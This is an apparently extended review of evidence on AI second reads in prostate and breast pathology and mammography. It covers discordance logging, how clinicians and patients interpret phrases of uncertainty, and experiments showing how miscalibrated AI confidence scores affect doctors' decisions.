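| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Surveillance was no longer offered |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | None |
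| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | None |

The final grade matched the program's in nine of the 19 cases and matched neither the program's nor the first pathologist's in the other ten. It fell between the two grades in four of those ten, as in the third row, and outside them in six, so the second pathologist was clearly not just choosing a compromise. In two of those six, the program gave a higher grade than the first pathologist, and the final grade was lower than both.

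These cases make it hard to say how much of the 5.4% is due to the AI. The program prompted the second look, but in half of the grade changes the final grade was not the one it had given. In the last row, it had agreed with the pathologist. Another specialist reviewing the same number of randomly chosen cases might also have changed some grades, but the study did not make that comparison. It also had no expert panel to establish the correct grade, because waiting for one would have delayed the reports. The final grade is the opinion of the pathologists who settled the case, and a different colleague might have led to a different grade.

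The workload was too much for Site C, which joined the study late and reported only 11 cases in the second-read phase before the researchers cut the phase short. They blame the detailed data entry and the compulsory adjudication. Site A handled the workload, but the protocol required adjudication in 36% of its cases, whereas its pathologists had asked for another opinion in only 8% before they started using the program. A laboratory can reduce the workload by narrowing its definition of discordance or by applying the procedure to a sample of cases.

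### How often a lone flag is right

The highest-stakes disagreement occurs when the AI flags possible cancer in a case that the pathologist has called benign. Even an accurate program's flags will usually be wrong here, because few of these cases contain cancer. For example, if the pathologist missed cancer in 20 of 1,000 cases called benign, a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 18 of those 20 cases and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980.

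- It flags 90% of the 20 missed cancers, which gives 18 true flags.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the 980 benign cases, which gives 49 false flags.
- Of the 67 flags, 18 are right, or 27%.

A pathologist who learns to expect three false alarms for every cancer may start to dismiss flags too quickly. But a flag still raises the chance of cancer from 2% to 27%, which easily justifies ordering a stain.

The real figure is probably lower. A vendor measures sensitivity on all cancers, and most of them are easy to see. A trained person has already overlooked the 20 missed cancers, and some will be hard for the program for the same reason. In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, nine of the program's 11 missed cases were ASAP, which is also the category pathologists find hardest to agree on.

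*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* gives larger numbers from mammography, for a program that rules out mammograms it classifies as normal. Of the 148 cancers in the data that radiologists had missed, the program kept 66 for a human to read and ruled out the other 82, so its sensitivity for cancers that radiologists miss was only 45%. With that sensitivity, the program in the example would flag nine of the 20 missed cancers. There would still be 49 false flags, so only 9 of 58 flags, or 16%, would be right. The program would also fail to flag 11 of the missed cancers instead of two, and the pathologist would take the lack of a flag as agreement.

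Other mammography studies had similar findings. In Strasbourg, when the first reader missed a cancer, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52 readings, although the absence of a mark may have influenced the second readers. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study, told AuntMinnie (*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*) that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was less certain.

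A tired or interrupted pathologist can overlook an obvious focus of cancer that a program would have no particular trouble detecting. When Sandbank and colleagues tested their program, it found all four invasive breast cancers that one of the two study pathologists had called benign.

The counts from Articulate Pro allow a rough check on the calculation. In the second-read phase, the program flagged 22 of the 65 cases with a final diagnosis of benign. Two further cases changed from benign to cancer or ASAP. If the program flagged both, 2 of the 24 flags (8%) were correct. Its specificity was only 66%, partly because a single false flag on any slide counts against the whole case. The same paper reports much higher positive predictive values, 93% at site A and 95% at site B, because these cover every flagged case, and most of the men had cancers that the pathologist had also found.

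### Flags in routine use

An earlier deployment in Israel shows what reviewing such flags involves. Maccabi Healthcare Services began to use Ibex's program as a second read for breast biopsies in December 2019. Sandbank and colleagues, some of whom worked for Ibex, describe 5,954 cases from March 2020 to June 2021. The program raised an alert if it suspected something more serious than the pathologist had diagnosed:

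| Alert | Pathologist's diagnosis | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | Benign | 272 |
| Invasive cancer | Cancer confined to the ducts, or atypical ductal hyperplasia | 81 |
| Cancer confined to the ducts, or atypical ductal hyperplasia | Benign | 237 |

(Atypical ductal hyperplasia is an abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer.)

On review, 75% of the alerts needed no change to the diagnosis. The usual causes were dead tissue, benign fibrous growths and ordinary hyperplasia, all of which can resemble cancer. The other 25% led to extra sections or stains. The paper describes four amended reports but does not give the total, so the share of alerts that were right is unknown. One important amendment concerned a 30-year-old woman first diagnosed with cancer confined to the ducts, with possible early invasion. After the alert, the pathologist found several invasive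 areas, and these tested positive for HER2, which affects treatment.

The best evidence on how readers respond to such flags comes from breast screening in Germany. In PRAIM, described by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had called a mammogram normal but the program found it highly suspicious. It showed them where to look and asked them to reconsider. Among 260,739 women, the following happened:

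- The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts.
- They accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156.
- The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 diagnoses of cancer.

At least 9% of the alerts were therefore right (204 of 2,233). Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though each mammogram had two readers and the other one might have caught some of them. The researchers don't know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right, because women whose alerts were rejected did not necessarily have further tests. Seeing who develops cancer will take two to three years of follow-up. Examinations with alerts also took longer to read, with a median of 99 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those the program did not classify.

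Panels of radiologists can be even more sceptical than individuals. ScreenTrustCAD was a Swedish study of 54,991 women in which a program and two radiologists read mammograms, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the program and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the program had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of one radiologist. The panel may have been good at identifying the program's few correct flags, or it may have required too much evidence before acting on them and dismissed cancers. Later diagnoses are needed to tell which, and the investigators had not yet analysed them.

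Experience with human readers suggests that some dismissed flags will prove right. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that one of the two radiologists had called the mammogram negative in 23% of cancers found at screening. Women whom a panel cleared after discussing their mammograms were also more likely to develop cancer later than women whose mammograms both radiologists had called normal.

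### Error, borderline case or different rule

A good way to judge a disagreement is to compare it with how often pathologists disagree with each other on the same kind of case. In Articulate Pro, the kappa for Grade Group between the program and the pathologists was 0.51 at site A and 0.38 at site B. The study's pathologists had a kappa of 0.63 with each other in a grading exercise before the AI phases. Browning and colleagues consider the program's agreement with pathologists similar to what one might expect between pathologists. Their view is fair for site A but generous for site B, although the grading exercise used different slides and a different version of kappa. About three quarters of the grade differences were a single step.

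The causes of disagreement call for different responses:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The pathologist overlooks an invasive focus, or the program marks dead tissue as cancer | Find the evidence that settles it and correct the diagnosis |
| Borderline case | A tumour with almost equal shares of patterns 3 and 4 | Get another opinion and, if doubt remains, describe it |
| Different rule | The program and the pathologist use different cut-offs for a minor pattern | Agree on one rule and adjust the program or the comparison |

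Borderline cases are common in breast pathology too. Sandbank's two study pathologists disagreed on 58 of 436 biopsies (13.3%), though the set deliberately included many difficult ones. Sandbank and colleagues also cite a study in which agreement was as low as 48% for the least reproducible diagnoses, including atypia. If half of a laboratory's pathologists would agree with the program, calling either answer an error is misleading, and more stains are unlikely to help.

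Differences in rules are harder to spot because each answer looks reasonable on its own. *Critical evaluation of artificial intelligence as a digital twin of pathologists* (Eminaga, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI program vPatho with the original reports on 136 surgically removed prostates. In these specimens, the second most common pattern counts towards the Gleason score only if it makes up at least 5% of the tumour. Otherwise, the most common pattern counts twice.

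Suppose the program measures 93% pattern 3 and 7% pattern 4. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is Grade Group 2. Earlier work by the same team found that pathologists estimate tumour areas at about half their measured size. A pathologist who estimates the pattern 4 at 3.5% will leave it out under the 5% rule and report 3 + 3 = 6, which is Grade Group 1. The program and the pathologist have identified the same patterns and applied the rule correctly.

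When Eminaga and colleagues raised the program's cut-off to 10% to allow for this, its agreement with the reports rose from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.64, although it was no better at recognising cancer. The higher agreement does not prove that the pathologists' grades were right, since the program's measurement may be more accurate. The two grades still differed for 55 of the 136 patients, in some cases probably because the tumour was close to the cut-off.

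### Keeping a discordance log

A single case seldom reveals a difference in rules. It shows up when the laboratory looks back over 50 disagreements and finds that the program gave the higher grade in most tumours with a little pattern 4. For that, the laboratory needs a record of each disagreement with at least these items:

- the locked diagnosis, the AI output and the program's version
- the rule that made the difference count
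- the method of adjudication, and whether the second pathologist knew the earlier answers
- the final diagnosis and the likely cause of the disagreement
- the reason, if the pathologist dismissed the flag without adjudication

The software version matters because vendors change their programs. During PRAIM, the software had ten updates, and three changed the AI models. The reason for skipping adjudication also matters. In Articulate Pro, pathologists left four differences in grade unresolved even though the protocol required adjudication, and Browning and colleagues could not establish why.

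The log should include flags the pathologist rejected, and someone should recheck those patients when they have another biopsy or an operation. Otherwise the laboratory will count the cancers the program helped find but not the correct flags its pathologists dismissed. Sites A and B also had boards of pathologists, urologists and oncologists who judged whether each changed report could have affected treatment. Few laboratories could convene a board for every disagreement, but a board could review the changed reports every few months.

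Site C's experience with data entry suggests that staff will keep the log only if it is quick to fill in. The laboratory's computer system can automatically record the diagnosis, the AI's output and version, and the times, so the pathologist only has to add the cause of the disagreement and, for a dismissed flag, a brief explanation.

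## How treating clinicians understand statements of confidence and disagreement

After sign-out, the report has to make sense without the pathologist there to explain it. If it reads "Grade Group 2. AI result: Grade Group 3," one urologist may take the AI result as a warning, while another may take it as a sign that the laboratory checked the case carefully. A laboratory could test how urologists interpret the AI result by giving them the same report with and without it, then asking how likely they think each grade is and what they would offer the patient.

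A PubMed search finds no such experiment for either a disagreement flag or a confidence score, though it could miss a preprint or a conference paper. The evidence in this section is therefore indirect.

*Machine Learning-Driven Probability Scoring Enhances Diagnostic Certainty and Reduces Costs* concerns SynTuition, an orthopaedic algorithm that estimates the probability of infection around an artificial joint. Doctors in a survey left between 5.1% and 43.4% of cases undecided, depending on who answered, while the algorithm left 0.4% undecided. These figures show how often the algorithm gives a clear answer, but not how a surgeon would interpret a result of 70%.

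### Pathologists' own phrases of doubt

Treating clinicians are already used to pathology reports that express uncertainty. According to *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, 35% of surgical pathology reports do so, with phrases such as "consistent with" or "cannot exclude".

*Clinicians are from Mars and pathologists are from Venus* (Powsner, Costa and Homer, 2000) reports that surgeons misunderstood pathology reports 30% of the time in an open-book test. Experienced surgeons did better but still made mistakes.

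Other researchers have studied the phrases used in reports, usually by asking people how certain each one sounds. Attanoos and colleagues (1996), in *Phraseology in Pathology Reports*, took the 13 most common descriptive phrases from 300 reports and found that interpretations varied widely among both pathologists and surgeons. Galloway and Taiyeb (2011), in *The Interpretation of Phrases Used to Describe Uncertainty in Pathology Reports*, asked 203 pathologists, other doctors and medical students to assign a probability to each phrase. Answers varied widely for every phrase except "diagnostic of". Consultant pathologists' answers for "in keeping with" ranged from 25% to 100%, so one consultant might use it for a diagnosis she thinks is probably wrong and another only when she is sure.

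Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014) surveyed 76 physicians at tumour boards, the American equivalent of the multidisciplinary meeting, and the percentages they assigned also varied widely. *Communicating Uncertainty in Surgical Pathology Reports* (Bracamonte, Gibson and colleagues) surveyed staff and trainee pathologists and clinicians at one teaching hospital. Answers varied widely within each of the four groups, and comments about missing or ambiguous immunohistochemistry caused particular trouble.

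A more recent survey, *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports* (Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer, 2024), also asked what readers would do. Seven pathologists and 29 clinicians at a cancer centre in Jordan read nine invented diagnoses, each qualified by a different phrase, and rated how certain each one sounded from 1 to 10. The table shows average ratings for six of the phrases.

| Phrase | Pathologists | Clinicians |
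|---|---|---|
| Indefinite for | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Cannot rule out | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Cannot exclude | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Suspicious for | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Compatible with | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Consistent with | 8.8 | 9.4 |

On average, clinicians and pathologists understood most phrases as expressing similar certainty. The exception was "compatible with", which sounded more certain to clinicians (p = 0.009). This misunderstanding is more dangerous than the reverse, because a clinician who is too sure may treat too soon. But the difference could still be chance, since the survey tested nine phrases and a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

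Individual ratings varied much more. All seven pathologists rated "indefinite for" 4 or 5, while the clinicians' ratings ranged from 1 to 8. For "favor" and "cannot rule out", some clinicians chose 1 and others chose 10.

### Variation between any two people

Evidence that pathologists and clinicians interpret statements of confidence differently is mixed, although these surveys are often cited as proof. Prieto, Vollmer and Shea (2022), in *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, surveyed 160 physicians and found wide variation but no significant difference between pathologists and treating physicians.

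Pathologists and surgeons can often misunderstand each other even when both groups give a phrase the same average meaning. Suppose three pathologists use "suspicious for" to mean 40%, 60% and 80%, and three surgeons read it as 40%, 60% and 80%. Both groups average 60%, but only three of the nine possible pairings of a pathologist with a surgeon agree, and in two the surgeon is off by 40 percentage points. A laboratory could not fix this by telling surgeons that pathologists generally mean a lower probability than surgeons assume, because the averages are equal.

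The same phrase can also be clear in one place and unclear in another. *Communicating certainty in pathology reports* (Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley, 2022) studied three large American centres and found the strongest agreement on "diagnostic of" and "consistent with" and the weakest on "suspicious for" and "compatible with". But in Jordan, ratings of "compatible with" were among the least spread out. Clinicians probably learn what a phrase means from the pathologists they work with. A laboratory that borrows wording from a paper therefore cannot assume its own clinicians will read it as the paper's participants did.

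Almost all of this research compares one opinion with another. Researchers can also check a phrase against what the patient turned out to have, as they do when they test a score's calibration. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* did this for lymph node samples from dogs and cats. When a report used "cannot rule out", the suspected diagnosis was correct 28.6% of the time. A hospital could do the same with its own archive and tell its clinicians the result, which would be more useful than another survey of how people interpret the words.

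### Acting on doubt

A difference in interpretation matters to the patient if it changes treatment. Jaber and colleagues asked clinicians and pathologists whether they would start treatment on the basis of each diagnosis. Nearly all would treat after "consistent with" or "compatible with". Almost half the clinicians, but none of the pathologists, would treat a bone tumour reported as "suspicious for osteosarcoma". After "favor", most clinicians would treat but most pathologists would not. With only seven pathologists, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.16 and 0.08, respectively).

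"Cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" mean the same thing, yet most people in both groups would treat after the first and not after the second. The difference probably has more to do with the cases than the phrases. The first phrase referred to a fungus in lung fluid that might be *Aspergillus*, and the second to a mass in the pancreas that might be cancer. Antifungal drugs are less drastic than pancreatic surgery or chemotherapy, so doctors will accept more doubt before prescribing them.

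The same would apply to an AI score. A 64% chance of cancer could be enough for a urologist to arrange a second biopsy but not to remove the prostate. A study of AI statements therefore has to ask clinicians what they would do for a particular patient, because asking how certain "64%" sounds would not reveal this difference.

Radiology has stronger evidence that hedged wording affects follow-up care. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites work by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of another scan was 75% after a report said "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after a report called the cyst benign. The paper also cites a study of abdominal ultrasound in a children's emergency department, in which uncertain reports more often led to CT scans and longer stays.

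Some of those extra scans were surely appropriate, because some of the doubt was real. *The rules of actionable reporting*, an article for radiologists, distinguishes honest statements of uncertainty from hedging, which it describes as evasion to avoid commitment. An automatic line such as "AI confidence: low" could have the same effect as hedging even when the pathologist has no doubt. If the pathologist has stained the tissue and settled the diagnosis, a urologist who orders another biopsy because of that line needlessly exposes the patient to the risk of bleeding and infection.

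### Turning a result into a probability

Reporting confidence as a number would at least stop readers from taking the same phrase to mean different levels of confidence. The studies of phrases pathologists use to express confidence are the best argument for reporting a number, provided it is calibrated. But the clinician still has to combine the number with everything else known about the patient, and doctors are often poor at this.

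Morgan and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate the chance of disease before and after common tests. The clinicians' median estimate for breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, although published evidence put it at 3–9%. Their estimate for pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray was 95%, compared with 46–65% from the evidence. They also overestimated the chance of disease after negative results.

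The usual explanation is that people neglect how common the disease is. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people rather than percentages, make this harder to forget. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 German physicians four diagnostic problems, some with percentages and others with counts. The physicians answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts.

In the earlier example of a program checking biopsies that a pathologist had called benign, only about a quarter of the flags are right. Few readers could work this out from the percentages alone, but with counts (18 cancers among 67 flags) they need only divide one number by the other. Even with counts, however, more than half of the physicians' answers were wrong, and they were answering written exercises rather than treating real patients.

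A calibrated score already reflects the base rate, so a urologist who reads "64% chance of cancer" does not have to adjust for it. He may still need to update the figure, for example if the patient's MRI looked highly suspicious, but he first has to know whether the program used the MRI too. If it did, he would be counting the same evidence twice, much like the radiologists who overlooked the overlap between their own reading and the AI's.

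Natural frequencies can also prevent confusion about what a percentage refers to, because the writer has to say what is being counted. "Of 100 biopsies with this result, 64 contained cancer" is hard to mistake for a measurement of tumour area.

Fixed verbal scales instead give each phrase an agreed meaning. Pathologists already have such scales for cell samples from the thyroid, salivary glands and urinary tract, among others, and each category corresponds to a particular risk of cancer. The best evidence on whether such scales work comes from outside medicine. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for probability. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official definitions when the numbers appeared beside the phrase than when readers had to look them up in a separate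 table.

That suggests a definition in the report will work better than one on the laboratory's website, though reading a climate statement is very different from reading a cancer diagnosis. General pathology has been slow to agree on any scale. Attanoos's team recommended a small set of accepted phrases in 1996, but Jaber and colleagues still described a lack of guidelines in 2024. They doubt anyone can easily define each phrase, but suggest laboratories could at least sort phrases into high and low certainty.

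### AI advice for doctors who are not image specialists

In several experiments, doctors who knew less about the task than a specialist received AI advice. Their situation was closer to the urologist's than that of the pathologists and radiologists in other experiments, though most of these doctors could examine at least some of the evidence themselves.

Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 British general practitioners (GPs) photographs of ten skin lesions, with details of invented patients. The GPs chose a diagnosis and a plan, saw the output of a fictitious AI program, and could then change their minds. The program was right about eight lesions, but labelled one benign lesion as malignant and one malignant lesion as benign.

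When the program's advice was correct, the GPs' share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on harder ones. On the two lesions where the program was wrong, the share fell from 46% to 22%. The 50 GPs gave 100 answers on those two lesions, so at least 24 of the 46 correct answers became wrong after the GPs saw the advice. The share of correct management plans fell from 54% to 25%. The GPs' confidence did not fall, and only five of them reliably resisted the wrong advice. GPs who regularly used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, were better at resisting it.

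The paper describes the advice as a diagnosis and mentions no confidence score, so we can't tell whether a low score would have helped. Most of the GPs had less than five years' experience, and they knew that no real patients were involved.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 222 doctors, who were either radiologists or worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each saw chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to either an AI program or a radiologist. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042), to the same level as the radiologists'.

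All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who accepted everything would have had a perfect score, and the experiment could not measure over-reliance. A mark on a slide might not help a urologist in the same way, because emergency doctors regularly look at chest X-rays and urologists seldom look at biopsies. The doctors saw no confidence score in this experiment either.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. An AI program gave each diagnosis a likelihood score from 0 to 100, which the clinicians could see. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the program, and a standard version improved this by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased versions, including one that gave high pneumonia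 scores to anyone aged 80 or over, reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Highlighting the part of the X-ray behind the score did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

A wrong answer shown with a confident score therefore misled many of these clinicians. Everyone who saw the program's answer also saw its score, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and the answer "pneumonia" without a score might have done just as much harm.

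The most recent experiment tested a program that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's written case notes and suggests a decision (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, preprint). The program calculates probabilities but does not display them. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each assessed two children with the program and two without. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the program's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was incorrect.

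The difference between the two figures, though large, was not significant, and the second figure comes from only ten decisions. Six of those ten concerned one child, whose notes included a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. Two of six participants got this case right with the program's wrong suggestion, compared with three of six without the program. Participants also did slightly better without the program (66.7%) than with a correct suggestion from it.

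Training may have made a difference. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but a test on so few decisions can easily mislead.

| Experiment | Confidence value shown? | Effect of correct advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micocci and colleagues | None mentioned | Correct diagnoses rose by 13–17 points | Fell by 24 points |
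| Gaube and colleagues | None mentioned | A mark on the image added 5.7 points for non-radiologists | Not tested |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes, a score for each diagnosis | Accuracy rose by 2.9 points | Fell by 11.3 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | No | 62.5% correct (66.7% with no program) | 40.0% correct |

None of these experiments compared the same advice with and without a confidence score, so they don't show whether a laboratory should report one. They do give good reason to expect that non-specialists will often follow wrong advice.

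A treating clinician could be more vulnerable than the GPs, who at least had a photograph of the lesion to compare with the advice. But a pathologist has already checked the result the clinician receives, which should remove many of the program's errors. The clinician also knows things that the pathologist and the program may not. If the pathologist reports a benign biopsy but the MRI showed a large, highly suspicious mass, a urologist has good reason to doubt the biopsy whatever the AI score was. A reassuring score might make the urologist less willing to act on that doubt, which would be worth testing.

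### What clinicians say they want

According to *Clinicians talk shop* (Titus, 2003), an article in CAP TODAY magazine, every physician wants something different from pathologists. Robert Homer, who co-wrote the test for surgeons, agreed.

In the survey by Bracamonte and colleagues, clinicians fairly consistently preferred to clear up a doubtful diagnosis at a tumour board, face to face or by telephone over relying on a written comment. Pathologists, however, relied heavily on the comment. If clinicians feel the same way about AI, a note of disagreement may be most useful as a reason to call the laboratory. A call would help only if someone there can answer the clinician's question, which may be hard weeks later if the laboratory kept no record of how it settled the case.

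Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. In the autism study, about 90% of participants agreed that most people would learn to use the program very quickly. Yet several of them were confused by its most technical control, a slider that set the minimum probability the program required before labelling a behaviour. One participant asked for an explicit likelihood that the child needed a referral. The request is reasonable, but providing the number would not prove that it improves clinicians' referrals.

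In their test of surgeons, Powsner and colleagues also tried a streamlined format that should have been easier to read, but surgeons misunderstood it more often. A laboratory that chose its AI statement by asking clinicians which version they liked could likewise end up with one that they misunderstand more often.

### Patients who open the report first

The patient may well read the laboratory's report before the urologist does. Mirza describes a randomised study in which 2,238 adults read a prostate biopsy report and had to say whether it meant cancer. Of those who read a standard academic report, 39% answered correctly, compared with 93% of those who read a version written for patients that contained the same findings.

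This is the strongest evidence in this section that wording changes understanding, because readers were randomly assigned to versions and the question had a right answer. The study did not include an AI score, but if six in ten readers cannot tell from a standard report whether it describes cancer, few are likely to work out what "AI confidence 0.64" means for them.

Many patients who learn of a diagnosis online have nobody to ask at that moment. Mirza cites a survey of 2,412 people diagnosed with cancer in 2024, of whom 7% learned of it from an online portal. Of those portal users, 59% were alone at the time, and nearly half went straight to the internet. More than a third of those who went to the internet searched for five hours or longer before contacting their care team.

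Patients, like clinicians, differ in what they want. Three quarters of those surveyed would prefer to hear the diagnosis from a clinician, yet a slight majority of those who had learned it from the portal would choose the portal again. In an earlier survey in Michigan, 85% of patients with cancer were interested in meeting the pathologist, though clinicians there tended to assume that few would be. A laboratory deciding whether patients should see AI disagreements should therefore ask patients themselves, and then check separately what they understand.

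Patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain their pathology reports. *Stratifying Errors in Anthropic’s Chatbot Claude–Simplified Pathology Reports* (Steimetz et al., 2025) evaluated 1,134 reports simplified by Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. The reading level fell from about 13th grade to below 9th, but 57 simplified reports (5.0%) contained errors, ten of them serious enough to affect care. Newer models may well make fewer errors. The study did not test whether patients understood the simplified reports.

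Some of the errors arose from technical words that also have an everyday meaning. The chatbot took "stable" in "microsatellite stable", a result about the tumour's DNA, to mean that the cancer was growing slowly. A patient or a chatbot could easily make the same kind of mistake with statements about AI confidence or disagreement, reading "low-confidence cancer" as a mild cancer or "AI disagreed" as a sign that the pathologist was wrong.

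## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong, and how to detect it

A reader who interprets a confidence score as the laboratory intended can still make a worse decision if the score is wrong. Suppose a prostate tumour has nearly equal shares of patterns 3 and 4. The pathologist leans towards Grade Group 3, but the program gives Grade Group 2. On tumours like this one, the program is correct about 75% of the time.

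- If the program displays 95%, she may give way and sign out Grade Group 2. Should the program be wrong, the man could choose surveillance for a cancer that doctors would usually treat.
- If it displays 55%, she will probably keep Grade Group 3. Should the program be right, he loses the option of surveillance and may have his prostate removed unnecessarily.

Some displays understate confidence by design. The program used in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) displayed the gap between its top two answers, as the one for laryngeal biopsies did, so a probability of 75% appeared as 50%.

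### Experiments that raised or lowered the number

To measure the harm, researchers have to change the displayed confidence while keeping the AI's answers the same. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 126 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

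In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, between people's first and final answers.

| Average confidence shown | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy | Gain when people knew about the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 | 12.5 (told it was well calibrated) |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

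People therefore lost around 40% of the benefit of the AI when the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low. Only 11 of the 42 who saw inflated scores thought the scores were too high, and only 12 of the 42 who saw deflated scores thought they were too low.

They had little chance of noticing. They had seen ten photographs before giving their opinion, without learning the right answers. An AI that reports 80% confidence should get eight of ten right, and this one got seven. Even someone who knew every answer would need about 140 photographs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. A pathologist who relies on her impression of a program has the same problem, and she may never learn the true diagnosis in many of her cases.

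The last column comes from a second experiment with another 126 people. The researchers told them at the start whether the AI was overconfident, unconfident or well calibrated, and showed them whether each final answer was right during ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose to 80.4%, so accuracy did not improve. People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before. A laboratory that knows its scores are too high should therefore correct or remove them, because a printed warning may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

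The wording of a warning can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time accepted fewer of its errors than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time.

By contrast, the older *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found in four tasks that overstating a well-calibrated AI's confidence could improve people's final answers. This makes sense if people give the AI too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did. But the researchers adjusted the scores using a model of how people respond to advice. An exaggerated score that offsets one pathologist's scepticism would mislead a colleague who takes it literally, and a urologist who read it in the report could not recover the original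 score.

### When the AI's confidence becomes the reader's own

A displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 American adults to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence each time. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.

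The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so its confidence matched its accuracy closely on average. Participants working alone were right only 64% of the time, but their self-confidence moved towards the AI's when they worked with it (a standardised effect of 0.42, conventionally small to medium). Most of that shift remained after the AI was removed (0.30). More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage, but this link disappeared in the later stages.

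Participants who were told after each question whether they were right shifted less, and by the last stage their shift was no longer statistically significant. However, every group used the AI, so some of the change may have come from practice.

Most participants were already overconfident, and moving towards the AI's higher confidence made their calibration worse. If the same happens to pathologists, a program that displays 95% all day could make them surer of diagnoses they reach without it. That could affect whether they write "consistent with" or "suspicious for" in a report, even if the laboratory never shows the score to a urologist. Nobody appears to have tested this.

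### How far this carries to clinicians

City photographs and income questions carry no risk to a patient, and the participants had no professional knowledge to rely on. No published experiment seems to have given clinicians the same AI answers with the confidence randomly raised or lowered. Rezaeian's breast ultrasound study compared high and low scores, but the scores came from the program, so the low ones probably belonged to harder images.

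In the nearest clinical test, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases as written reports without images, so the residents were in much the same position as a treating clinician. Each report included a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 85%" and a short interpretation. For every case, half the residents saw an estimate that matched expert opinion and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

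| Residents choosing the right management | Sound estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Early-stage residents' correct answers on malignant cases fell from 23 in 25 to 12 in 25. Advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, hardly changed. The wrong estimates amounted to wrong advice and came with a matching interpretation, so the experiment does not show the effect of attaching an inflated score to a correct diagnosis. The errors were also far larger than the ten points in the photograph experiment. Still, the experiment does show that a number in a written report can change what doctors do next, especially if they have little experience of the subject.

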